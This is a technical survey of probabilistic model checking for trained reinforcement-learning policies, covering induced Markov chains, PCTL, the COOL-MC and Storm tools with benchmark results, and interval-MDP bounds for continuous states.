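# Probabilistic Model Checking of Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policies

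## Policies, Markov models and the probability to be computed

Probabilistic model checking is a family of methods for computing how likely a random system is to fail or to finish its job. Engineers first used it on systems such as communication protocols and unreliable hardware. Researchers now also apply it to policies that a computer has learned by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a learned policy is usually a neural network. The policy determines the actions, and a mathematical model of the environment gives the probabilities of what happens after each one. Together they define a random process, and one can compute, bound or estimate the probability that it ends badly.

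Learning by trial and error in this way is called reinforcement learning. At each step the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. Training repeats this process many times and adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per run. If the policy is a neural network, training adjusts the network's weights.

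### Average reward and the chance of failure

A policy with a high average reward can still fail often. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving, loses 20 for a collision, which ends the run, and loses a few points for the time it takes. A slow policy that never collides and loses 4 points for time averages 6. A fast policy that loses 1 point for time and collides in one run out of ten also averages 6, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 6. An average of 6 implies only that at most about 13 per cent of runs end in a collision, because no run can score above 10 and no run with a collision can score above −20. An operator who needs fewer than one collision in a hundred runs therefore can't tell from this average whether a policy meets that requirement.

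Raising the penalty discourages collisions, but Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that a reward function only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. In the special case where the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discount for delay, the average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. Even then, the figure in a training log is an average over sampled runs, often with exploratory actions mixed in, and training does not compare it with a threshold. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a tool of that name for checking trained policies, adds that it is hard to tell at any given moment whether a policy has trained for long enough.

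### From a policy to a Markov chain

The usual environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions available in each state. For every state s and available action a, it gives the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to each possible next state s′, and these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that matter. An MDP used for training also has rewards, which are unnecessary for checking.

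Later sections compare methods on a small example. A robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 3, the goal is cell 0, and there is a hazard in cell 10. In cells 1 to 9 the robot has two actions. "Walk" moves it one cell towards the goal with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it slips one cell towards the hazard. "Wait" leaves it where it is. The run ends when the robot reaches cell 0 or cell 10. The trained policy chooses "Walk" in every cell from 1 to 9.

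That policy is deterministic, since it picks one action per state, and memoryless, since the choice depends only on the current state. A stochastic policy instead gives each action a probability π(a | s) and samples an action according to these probabilities. A neural network can represent either kind of policy. It typically outputs one score or probability per action, and the agent either takes the action with the highest value or samples one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes stateless agents, which use feed-forward networks, from stateful agents, which use recurrent networks that carry information over from earlier steps.

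Once a policy makes every choice, only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, a process with a single distribution over next states in each state. For a deterministic policy, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′).

For a stochastic policy it is an average over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′).

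The chain's transition probabilities thus combine the randomness of the policy and the environment. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains this for policies that run on quantum hardware. In the corridor, the chain under the walking policy has eleven states. From each of the nine middle cells, it moves left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3.

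Giving a policy memory makes its induced chain larger. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, defines the induced chain for a policy that may use its whole history. Each state of that chain is an entire path, so there are infinitely many states. If the policy has only finitely many memory settings, a finite chain is enough, with the current memory setting forming part of each state. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of numbers, which can have an enormous number of possible settings, so most work on checking neural policies assumes a memoryless policy. A memoryless policy that sees only a camera reading instead of the full state still induces an ordinary chain on the states, provided the model fixes which reading each state produces.

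### Stating the requirement

The simplest quantity to compute is a reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a given set of states, here the hazard. A policy with a low hazard probability can still fail at its task. A robot that waits in cell 3 forever has a hazard probability of 0 but never delivers anything. The reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching the goal without first entering the unsafe set, reveals this failure because it is also 0 for that policy.

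Each quantity needs a horizon, which is the number of steps it covers. The horizon can be bounded, as in "within 20 steps", or unbounded, as in "ever". The choice can change the value considerably, as the corridor example will show.

Requirements of this kind have a standard notation, probabilistic computation tree logic or PCTL. Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, presented it for statements that combine a deadline with a probability, for example that a system answers a request within two seconds in at least 98 per cent of cases, together with algorithms for checking them on a Markov chain. A PCTL formula puts a probability threshold on a property of runs. For the corridor one might require

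P≥0.99 [ ¬hazard U goal ].

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot stays out of the hazard until it reaches the goal. The bounded version of until adds a step limit, as in U≤20. "Eventually" (written F or ◇) is an until with nothing to avoid, so P≤0.01 [ F hazard ] requires the chance of ever entering the hazard to be at most 0.01. Strictly, a PCTL formula is either true or false in a state, but in practice people mostly compute the probability, written P=? [ … ], and then compare it with a threshold of their choice.

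### The equations

Write p(s, k) for the probability of entering the target set within k steps, starting from s. It equals 1 if s is already in the target. It equals 0 if s is outside the target and no steps remain. In every other case the run takes one step and the question starts again from the new state with one step fewer:

p(s, k) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · p(s′, k − 1).

A reach-avoid probability satisfies the same recursion, with p fixed at 0 in the unsafe states. The calculation starts at k = 0 and increases k by one each round, and each round requires one pass over the chain's transitions.

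With an unbounded horizon the step counter drops out, and the recursion becomes a system of linear equations with one unknown per state:

p(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · p(s′).

This system can have more than one solution. For example, if the policy waits in cell 3, the equation for that cell is p(3) = p(3), which every number satisfies. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* describes the remedy, which is to first find all states from which the target can't be reached and set their probabilities to 0. This takes only a search through the graph of possible moves and no arithmetic. A similar search finds the states with probability exactly 1. The remaining equations have a unique solution. In the paper's worked example, a chain of six states, only two unknowns remain, and solving for them by hand gives 0.8 and 8/9.

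Solving a large chain directly takes too much computation, so checkers often go back to the step-by-step recursion and run it until the values settle. This method, called value iteration, approaches the right answer from below. Stopping when no value changes by more than a small tolerance, which is the obvious rule, does not guarantee an error below that tolerance. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, value iteration on a four-state MDP with a tolerance of 0.001 stops at 0.74849 for the initial state. The true value is 0.75, so the error is about 0.0015. "Exact" in this field therefore means that the calculation covers every state and transition of the chain, though the result can still contain numerical error.

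### The corridor solved

Let h(i) be the probability that the walking robot, now in cell i, reaches the hazard before the goal. At the ends h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1. In between,

h(i) = 2/3 · h(i − 1) + 1/3 · h(i + 1).

Multiply by 3 and rearrange, and this becomes

h(i + 1) − h(i) = 2 · [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

Each cell towards the hazard thus adds twice as much probability as the one before it. Starting from h(0) = 0, the increments are h(1), 2h(1), 4h(1) and so on, which add up to h(i) = (2ⁱ − 1) · h(1). The condition h(10) = 1 gives h(1) = 1/1023, and from the start cell

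h(3) = (2³ − 1)/(2¹⁰ − 1) = 7/1023 ≈ 0.0068,

or about one run in 146. This is the old problem of the gambler's ruin in disguise. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the general formula for a gambler who holds i dollars, wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and stops at N dollars or at nothing. Setting p = 1/3, i = 3 and N = 10 gives the same 7/1023, with the robot's hazard in the place of the gambler's fortune.

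| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h × 1023 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1023 |
| h | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 1 |

The walking robot reaches one end or the other with probability 1, so its reach-avoid probability is 1016/1023, about 0.9932. This probability meets the requirement of 0.99 but would not meet one of 0.995.

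The probability of reaching the hazard depends on the horizon. The hazard is seven cells from the start, so the probability is 0 for the first six steps. Within seven steps it is (1/3)⁷ = 1/2187, the chance of seven slips in a row. It rises to 23/19683, about 0.0012, within ten steps and to about 0.0045 within twenty, which is two thirds of its value with no step limit. A run lasts fewer than nine steps on average, but the runs that end in the hazard are long ones with many slips, so a check with a horizon set by the typical run would miss most of them.

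Suppose a stochastic policy makes the robot toss a fair coin in each cell, walking on heads and waiting on tails. The waiting cancels out of the unbounded equations, so the probability is again 7/1023. The probability within seven steps, however, falls to (1/6)⁷, which is 1/128 of its earlier value. Someone who checked only the short horizon would conclude that this policy is far safer, although it only slows the robot down.

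### What a model checker takes in and gives out

Researchers solve realistic cases with software rather than by hand. The two programs that recur in this literature are PRISM, which Kwiatkowska and Parker describe, and Storm, an open-source checker about ten years old. Both read models written in the PRISM language, which consist of variables and guarded commands. Each command gives the condition under which an action is available, followed by the action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The whole corridor example can be written in a few lines of this language.

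```
mdp
module corridor
  cell : [0..10] init 3;
  [walk] cell>0 & cell<10 -> 2/3:(cell'=cell-1) + 1/3:(cell'=cell+1);
  [wait] cell>0 & cell<10 -> (cell'=cell);
  [stay] cell=0 | cell=10 -> (cell'=cell);
endmodule
```

The other input is a property, in PCTL or a related logic. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, divide the work into three steps. Storm first unfolds the description into an explicit list of states and transitions. It then simplifies the model and solves the equations. Finally, it returns a yes or no, a probability for the initial state, or a probability for every state, along with diagnostic information such as the policy that attains the best value. Their running example is a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states, and Storm computes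 the best possible chance of winning as 0.6314. Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815, so it is worth checking the precision setting before quoting a result.

A neural network does not fit directly into the PRISM language, so COOL-MC queries the network for its action in each state that the policy can reach and passes the resulting chain to Storm. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to policies for bridge maintenance, this chain "fully characterizes the observable behavior of the policy": the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probabilities of all outcomes. This is true within the model, but a real robot on a wetter floor might slip more often than one time in three, and the chain would not show this.

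### Checking, optimising and shielding

Checking a trained policy is a different task from finding the best one, although the same software does both. To optimise, the checker leaves all the actions open and puts a maximum or minimum over actions into the equations:

p(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · p(s′).

The result is then the best or worst probability that any policy could achieve. In the corridor, the hazard probability ranges from 0, for a robot that waits forever, to 7/1023, and the reach-avoid probability ranges from 0 to 1016/1023. The trained policy has the highest possible chance of success and, because every attempt carries some risk, also the highest possible chance of hitting the hazard. Volk and colleagues give an example in which a policy's probability is below the maximum. They extracted the policy that maximises the chance of winning the board game and computed its probability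 of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. This was 0.7726, which is the relevant figure for anyone who will use the winning policy, while a policy built to pick the cherries in time reaches 0.9121.

A model checker can compute an optimal policy from the same model, but there are still reasons to train a network and check it. A fixed policy chooses one action per state and may never visit large parts of the MDP, so its Markov chain can fit into memory when the full model does not. The network may also already exist, trained in a simulator for purposes that the model covers only in part, in which case a policy computed from the model would not replace it and the network itself needs checking.

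Shielding, the subject of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), blocks actions that carry too much risk while the policy runs. A shield assesses this risk using probabilities of the kind defined above, typically over a bounded number of steps. Suppose a shield forbids any action with more than a one-in-five chance of entering the hazard on the next step. In cell 9 it blocks "walk", so the robot can only wait. The hazard probability drops to 0, but the robot now gets stuck whenever it reaches cell 9, which happens with probability 7/511. Its chance of reaching the goal therefore falls from 0.9932 to 0.9863, below the 0.99 requirement that the unshielded policy met. A shielded policy still needs checking because the policy and shield together form a new policy with its own probabilities.

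### Beyond small finite chains

The corridor has eleven states and a known slip rate, and the other methods in this field exist because real problems lack one or another of these conveniences. Exact checking of the induced chain computes the probability itself, but only if the state space is small enough to list. Where positions and speeds vary continuously, interval abstraction groups them into regions and uses ranges of transition probabilities, though the resulting bound can lie far above the true risk. Simulation only requires running the policy in the model, however large the network, but an estimate from samples has a chance of being wrong. Supermartingale certificates prove a bound without listing states, using a function whose expected value falls as the run proceeds, but the policy often has to be smooth enough to analyse or be trained alongside its own proof. Comparative tests of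 robustness and feature reliance repeat an exact check with a changed input or policy, so they have the same size limit. Mazouni and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on verifying and testing neural policies and found that they shared neither goals nor assumptions. Some methods need the network's weights and others only its outputs, and some need a formal model of the environment and others only a simulator.

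## Exact checking of the Markov chain a trained policy produces

A finite environment model has finitely many states, and the policy returns an action in each one. A trained network can therefore be checked by recording the actions it returns instead of analysing its weights. COOL-MC works this way, and its developers, Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez, stress in *COOL-MC* that it takes the trained policy "exactly as is". The competing approach translates the network into mathematical constraints, which works only for certain architectures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) adds that this translation works poorly for networks with many layers and neurons.

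### How the tool builds the chain

COOL-MC needs a trained policy, a PCTL property and an environment model in the PRISM language. Training can run in a separate simulator or in the PRISM model, which COOL-MC can simulate for the learning program without first listing the model's states. A developer can pause training at any point and check the current policy.

The construction begins in the initial state. COOL-MC asks the network for its action there, looks up the possible outcomes of that action in the model, and adds them to the chain with their probabilities. It ignores the outcomes of all other actions. It then does the same in each new state until none is left, and hands the finished chain to Storm. In outline:

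```
build_chain(model, policy, property):
  chain   = empty
  waiting = [initial state]
  while waiting is not empty:
    s = next state from waiting
    if s is already in chain: skip it
    add s to chain
    if the property is already decided in s: go no further from s
    else:
      a = policy(s)                  # one query to the network
      for each s2 with T(s, a, s2) > 0:
        add the move s -> s2 with probability T(s, a, s2)
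        add s2 to waiting
  return chain                       # Storm computes the probability
```

In the corridor, the first query is in cell 3 and the network outputs "walk", so COOL-MC adds cells 2 and 4 to the chain, with transition probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Queries in those two cells add cells 1 and 5. After nine queries the chain has all eleven cells and 20 transitions. The MDP has 29 transitions because it also includes a "wait" transition in each of the nine middle cells. A policy that walks in cells 1 to 5 but waits in cell 6 would give a smaller chain of seven cells. The hazard is not among them, so the probability of reaching it is 0, and COOL-MC never explores cells 7 to 10.

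When the construction ends, COOL-MC has recorded one action for every state that the policy can reach. The computed probability depends only on these actions and the model, so two networks that choose the same actions in these states produce the same chain, regardless of their size. The network must always choose the same action in a given state, and the set of actions must be finite, but the method works with any network architecture or training algorithm.

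COOL-MC checks the trained network exactly as is, with one exception. A network may choose an action that the model does not allow in that state, such as a repair that costs more than the remaining budget. Gross explains that COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. It therefore checks the network combined with this rule, and the result applies only to a system that handles forbidden actions in the same way.

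An alternative is to check a simpler copy of the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that imitates a neural policy, and simulations that test whether results proved for the tree also hold for the network. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, the collision rate was 0.2 per cent for the network and 0.3 per cent for the tree. For a property concerning all the team's targets, the figures were 48.2 per cent for the network and 43.8 per cent for the tree. A proof about the copy therefore needs a statistical test before anyone can apply it to the network, and querying the network directly avoids this step.

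A copy can also agree with the original in nearly every state and still behave differently. Gross found a similar effect in experiments where a large language model wrote the weights of small policy networks and COOL-MC checked them. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states, yet met this requirement with probability 1. After the language model edited the weights to correct the network's actions in the other states, the share of states with an optimal action rose to 98.4 per cent, and the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Accuracy is measured over all states, including those the taxi never enters, but one wrong action on the route it takes can make every run violate the requirement.

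### The 2022 experiments

The first published results came from a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the benchmarks from *COOL-MC*, with sizes as states / transitions and times in seconds. The results are probabilities, except in the collision rows, which give the expected number of steps until a collision.

| Task | Quantity | Result | MDP | Induced chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
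| Frozen Lake | falls into the water | 0.18 | 17 / 152 | 14 / 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | 0 | 8,576 / 39,608 | 252 / 507 | 4.78 | 0 |
| Taxi | completes two jobs | 1 | 8,576 / 39,608 | 252 / 507 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Smart Grid | blackout within 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 271 / 10,144 | 40 / 176 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Stock Market | trader goes bankrupt | 0 | 14,760 / 89,506 | 130 / 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| James Bond | run ends within 15 steps | 0.23 | 172,032 / 3,182,592 | 159,744 / 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
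| Crazy Climber | run ends within 15 steps | 0 | 57,344 / 499,712 | 8,193 / 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| Collision, 10×10 | steps to collision | 470.73 | 1,077,628 / 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 / 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision, 11×11 | steps to collision | 546.18 | 1,885,813 / 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 / 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision, 12×12 | steps to collision | failed | 3,148,444 / 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 / 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

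Frozen Lake is a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee. The agent moves in the chosen direction one time in three and otherwise slips to one side. A 2022 policy trained for 100,000 episodes still fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross later used Storm to compute the highest possible probability of reaching the frisbee, which is 0.822. If every run ends either at the frisbee or in the water, even the best policy falls in with probability 0.178, so the 2022 policy was about as good as any policy can be, and its remaining risk comes from the ice rather than from poor training.

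The probabilities for individual states support this reading. All the falls happen from one cell between two holes, where the policy steers straight at the hole on the left. The agent never slips in the direction opposite to its choice, so steering left can only drop it into that hole, with probability 1/3, whereas steering up or down could drop it into either hole, with total probability 2/3. An average reward would not have shown where the falls happen or that steering at the hole was the right action.

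The collision benchmark, in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid, tested how well the method scales. If the expected time until collision is finite, the agent eventually collides with probability 1, since any chance of never colliding would make the expected time infinite. Policies with finite expected times therefore all have the same probability of ever colliding, so the expected time is more useful for comparing them. On the 10×10 grid, Storm ran out of memory building the whole MDP, but the chain under the trained policy fit in memory, as did the chain for the 11×11 grid. For the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC took almost two hours to build the chain, and Storm then failed to check it.

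How much fixing the policy shrinks the model depends on how much of the environment the policy controls. On the 10×10 grid, it removed three quarters of the transitions but only 7 per cent of the states. The obstacles move whatever the agent does, so the chain still includes every possible arrangement. The chains for the 10×10, 11×11 and 12×12 grids have exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states, which is the number of ways to place three objects on each grid. In the taxi task, the policy largely determines where the taxi goes and when it refuels, and the chain has only 3 per cent of the MDP's states.

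Even with such savings, the problem grows just as fast. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid would multiply the number of arrangements by 100. The number of transitions also grows roughly with the sixth power of the grid's side, so cutting the transitions to a quarter allows a side only about 26 per cent longer in the same memory.

### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 version of COOL-MC accepted stochastic policies but followed only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker replaced this with a construction that follows every action the policy might take. It first builds an MDP containing only these actions, then converts it into a Markov chain using the weighted average given earlier for stochastic policies.

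The corridor shows how the shortcut can miss a failure. Suppose that in every cell the robot waits with probability 0.6 and walks with probability 0.4. The most likely action is always "wait", so the shortcut produces a chain with the single state 3 and gives probability 0 of reaching either the hazard or the goal. The real robot, like the coin-tossing one earlier, is only slower than a robot that always walks, so its probabilities are still 7/1023 for the hazard and 1016/1023 for the goal. The shortcut's error in the goal probability is therefore about 0.993.

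Rare actions matter even more if a run can go on indefinitely. An agent that makes a fatal choice with probability 0.01 at each step fails within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 and eventually fails with probability 1, but the shortcut would give 0 for both probabilities.

Gross and Spieker compared three calculations on policies for simplified Atari games and a smaller version of the collision task. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects. Each entry gives the probability, the number of states and the total time.

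| Property | Likeliest action only | All the policy's actions | Whole MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7; 123; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496; 11 s | 1.0; 496; 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: is ever hit | 0.0; 8,192; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960; 1,313 s | 1.0; 40,960; 0.4 s |
| Collision within the time limit | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s | 1.0; 15,625; 2.0 s |

The shortcut of checking the whole MDP returned 1.0 every time, which is the highest probability any policy could produce. This matched the trained policy's probability for Freeway and the collision task, but was wrong by the largest possible margin for Crazy Climber. You can't tell from the result alone whether it is correct for the trained policy.

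In all three tasks, the stochastic policy's chain has as many states as the whole MDP, so the accurate calculation loses the reduction in states. A network that turns its scores into probabilities usually gives every action a nonzero probability, so the chain includes every state that any sequence of actions can reach. Only the number of transitions falls, because several actions often lead to the same next state and their transitions merge into one.

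Storm built and checked the whole Crazy Climber MDP in 0.4 seconds, while the chain with the same number of states took 1,313 seconds. Nearly all of that time went to querying the network and building the chain from its outputs, one state at a time.

Operators often train a stochastic policy and then deploy it so that it always takes the most probable action. The smaller chain is exact for such a system. The two constructions check different policies, so the relevant construction is the one that matches the deployed policy.

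### Quantum circuits and language models as policies

The construction uses only the policy's actions or their probabilities, so it also works for policies that are not ordinary neural networks. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, December 2025) applies it to policies that run on quantum hardware, using a method called QVerifier. Such a policy is a small quantum circuit with adjustable settings in place of weights. The circuit encodes the current state and passes it through a series of operations called gates, and a final measurement produces an action at random. Errors in real gates change the action probabilities.

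QVerifier calculates these probabilities on an ordinary computer, which avoids having to estimate them from many repeated measurements on a quantum device. It uses the circuit's density matrix, a table of numbers that describes the circuit's quantum state, including the effects of noise. The matrix's diagonal entries are the probabilities of the possible measurement outcomes. To study noise, QVerifier inserts an error process after every gate, recalculates the action probabilities in each state and builds a new chain from them.

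Gross trained one quantum and one classical policy for each of three tasks. Without noise, the quantum policies did slightly worse. In Freeway, the quantum policy reached the goal with probability 0.621, against 0.7 for the classical one. In Ski, a small navigation puzzle, the probabilities were 0.437 and 0.45. In Frozen Lake they were 0.03 and 0.04, far below the possible 0.82, but Gross was not trying to train strong policies. Errors that flip or scramble the quantum state lowered performance. A low level of amplitude damping, in which the circuit loses energy, raised the quantum policy's Ski result to 27 per cent above the classical policy's. One weak policy on a tiny task is little evidence that noise is useful, but it shows that a designer can't assume in advance whether a given kind of noise will raise or lower performance.

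The kind of policy makes no difference to the proof, but checking takes longer when the policy is slow to query. In the same experiments, the quantum and classical policies for Freeway both produced chains with 496 states and 2,080 transitions, yet checking took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 seconds for the classical one.

The quantum results are exact only when the noise in the model matches the noise in the policy's training and use. For a physical device, whose noise is partly unknown, Gross calls the chain an idealised approximation. The circuit must also be small enough for an ordinary computer to simulate, because each additional qubit quadruples the number of entries in the density matrix. Gross acknowledges that circuits small enough to check are also those for which a quantum computer offers the least advantage.

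In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used language models as policies in the same construction. One function turned each state into a written prompt, and another extracted an action from the reply. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The resulting probability applies only to that combination of prompt, model and extraction rule, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy to check. The open models they ran generally did worse than policies trained with deep reinforcement learning.

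Gross was still using COOL-MC in November 2026, with Storm 1.12.0, although Storm had reached version 1.13.0 that May. The tool now handles more kinds of policy than it did in 2022, and users can combine training with a shield, but the chains have not grown. The 2022 experiments checked chains of up to 1.77 million states, while none of Gross's 2026 studies on bridges, blood platelets, sepsis and weights written by language models checked one of more than about 28,000. Gross wrote or co-wrote all of these studies, so they are little evidence of how easily an outside team could apply the tool.

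### The need for a finite model

The main objection to exact checking is that it needs a finite, discrete model of the environment, which someone usually has to write by hand. That person must decide which variables matter, divide continuous quantities such as speed into a few levels, and supply a probability for every outcome. Such a model rarely exists for a car in traffic, and a coarse one written for the purpose may describe a different problem from the one the car faces. Policies with memory are even harder to check because they produce larger chains.

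A defender of the method can reply that many planning and maintenance problems already have this form. American inspectors rate bridges in whole numbers from 0 to 9, and researchers planned repairs with MDPs long before anyone trained a network to do it. For three bridges with a shared budget, *COOL-MC* reports an MDP with 50.9 million transitions and an induced chain with 227,468. The chain took under a minute to build and check. Blood banks also count their stock in whole units and days of shelf life.

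Researchers can also estimate the probabilities from data. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model that other researchers estimated from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The model groups patients into 716 clinical conditions and offers 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In this model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best, and the trained policy achieved 0.8751. However, the records date from 2001 to 2012, and the grouping discards much clinical detail. The model's creators intended it as a benchmark for learning algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

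The sepsis and blood-bank models are small enough for Storm to solve directly, and the resulting policy may be much safer than a trained one. In the platelet study, *COOL-MC*, the trained policy ran out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best policy from the full MDP. The sepsis policy reached the optimum, but Gross had trained it to imitate the optimal policy Storm had computed, so the result does not show that training can replace solving the model.

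Apart from the memory limit in the collision benchmark, Gross sees an advantage in the trained network itself. Storm's policy is a list of actions for numbered states, whereas the network takes 47 clinical measurements as input and can propose a treatment for a patient who matches none of those states. But the check covers only the listed states, so it offers no guarantee for that patient.

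## Bounding failure probabilities over continuous states with interval models

Exact checking follows the policy from one initial state. When positions and speeds are real numbers, there is usually a range of initial states. A robot that starts between 2.5 and 3.5 metres from its goal has infinitely many possible initial states, and each leads to a different Markov chain. Each chain may be easy to solve, because a short run with a few possible outcomes per step passes through finitely many states, but the result holds only for that initial state. The network may choose a different action if the robot starts a millimetre away, so checking many initial states proves nothing about the ones between them.

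Abstraction deals with this by grouping states into regions, called abstract states, and computing an upper bound on the failure probability for all states in each region. If a region's bound is below the threshold, every state in that region meets the requirement.

### Boxes and worst cases

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) introduced MOSAIC, an algorithm that computes such bounds for deterministic neural policies. They assume that the physics is known and deterministic, and that randomness comes from controller faults, such as a command failing to execute or executing twice.

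Each abstract state in MOSAIC is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. The algorithm first finds where in the box the network picks each action. For an action a, it adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a and positive elsewhere, then computes limits on this output over the box. If the upper limit is below 0, the network picks a everywhere in the box, and if the lower limit is above 0, it picks a nowhere in the box. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on both halves. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, produces smaller boxes with one action each.

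For each small box and each possible fault, MOSAIC then computes a new box that contains every state the system could be in one step later. The boxes and the fault probabilities form a finite MDP. The choices in this MDP are between the small boxes, because the true state could lie in any of them, and the network has already determined the actions. MOSAIC treats a box as a failure if it overlaps the failure states.

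A model checker then computes the maximum probability of failure within k steps. This is an upper bound for every point in the starting box, because the real run from any point corresponds to one way of making the choices, and the maximum is taken over all of them.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole). The networks had three layers of 64 units, and each action was repeated by mistake with probability 0.2. For the pendulum, the first MDP had about 160,000 states. MOSAIC then split the starting regions with high bounds and recomputed their bounds. After 50 rounds, the MDP had about 225,000 states, and the bounds were lower in many regions, including some where they fell from high values to 0. The cartpole MDP had up to about 75,000 states. The calculations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for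 the cartpole. Both covered only the first seven steps of a run, while training runs could last 1,000.

### Interval MDPs

MOSAIC relies on finding regions where the policy always does the same thing. Most stochastic policies have no such regions because their action probabilities change gradually from point to point. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore replaces the MDP with an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The true probabilities can be any numbers within these ranges that sum to 1.

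Even narrow probability ranges can have a large effect. In the board game from the first section, the best chance of winning with a fair die is 0.6314. Volk and colleagues replaced each die probability of 1/6 with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best chance of winning rose to 0.7961 when the probabilities within these ranges were chosen to help the players, and fell to 0.4315 when they were chosen to hurt them. A game lasts more than 20 rounds on average, so small differences in each round add up.

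In Bacci and Parker's 2022 model, the policy is the only source of chance. The environment is a function E, and taking action a in state s always leads to E(s, a). To build the interval MDP, they split each region R into parts R₁, R₂ and so on. For each part Rⱼ and each action a, they compute two things:

- a region Ê(Rⱼ, a) that contains E(s, a) for every state s in Rⱼ;
- a lower limit L(Rⱼ, a) and an upper limit U(Rⱼ, a) on the policy's probability π(a | s) for every state s in Rⱼ.

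Choosing part Rⱼ then leads to the region Ê(Rⱼ, a) with a probability between L(Rⱼ, a) and U(Rⱼ, a). If several actions lead to the same region, the bounds for that region are the sums of those actions' lower and upper bounds.

A variant of the step-by-step recursion from the first section, called robust value iteration, computes the bound. Write V(R, k) for the bound on failure within k steps from region R. It equals 1 if R contains any failure state, and 0 if R contains none and no steps remain. Otherwise

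V(R, k) = maxⱼ max_q Σ_R′ q(R′) · V(R′, k − 1),

where q ranges over all the probability distributions that the intervals for part Rⱼ allow.

A simple procedure finds the inner maximum. It gives every next region its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the regions with the highest failure bounds first, up to their upper limits. Suppose three next regions have failure bounds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their probability ranges are 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. The lowest values add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.3 goes to the first region, which reaches its upper limit, and 0.1 goes to the second. The worst distribution is therefore 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.29.

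### Why the bound is sound

The 2022 paper proves by induction on the number of steps k that the true failure probability p(s, k) is at most V(R, k) for every state s in R. With no steps left, p(s, 0) is 1 only if s is a failure state, in which case V(R, 0) is also 1.

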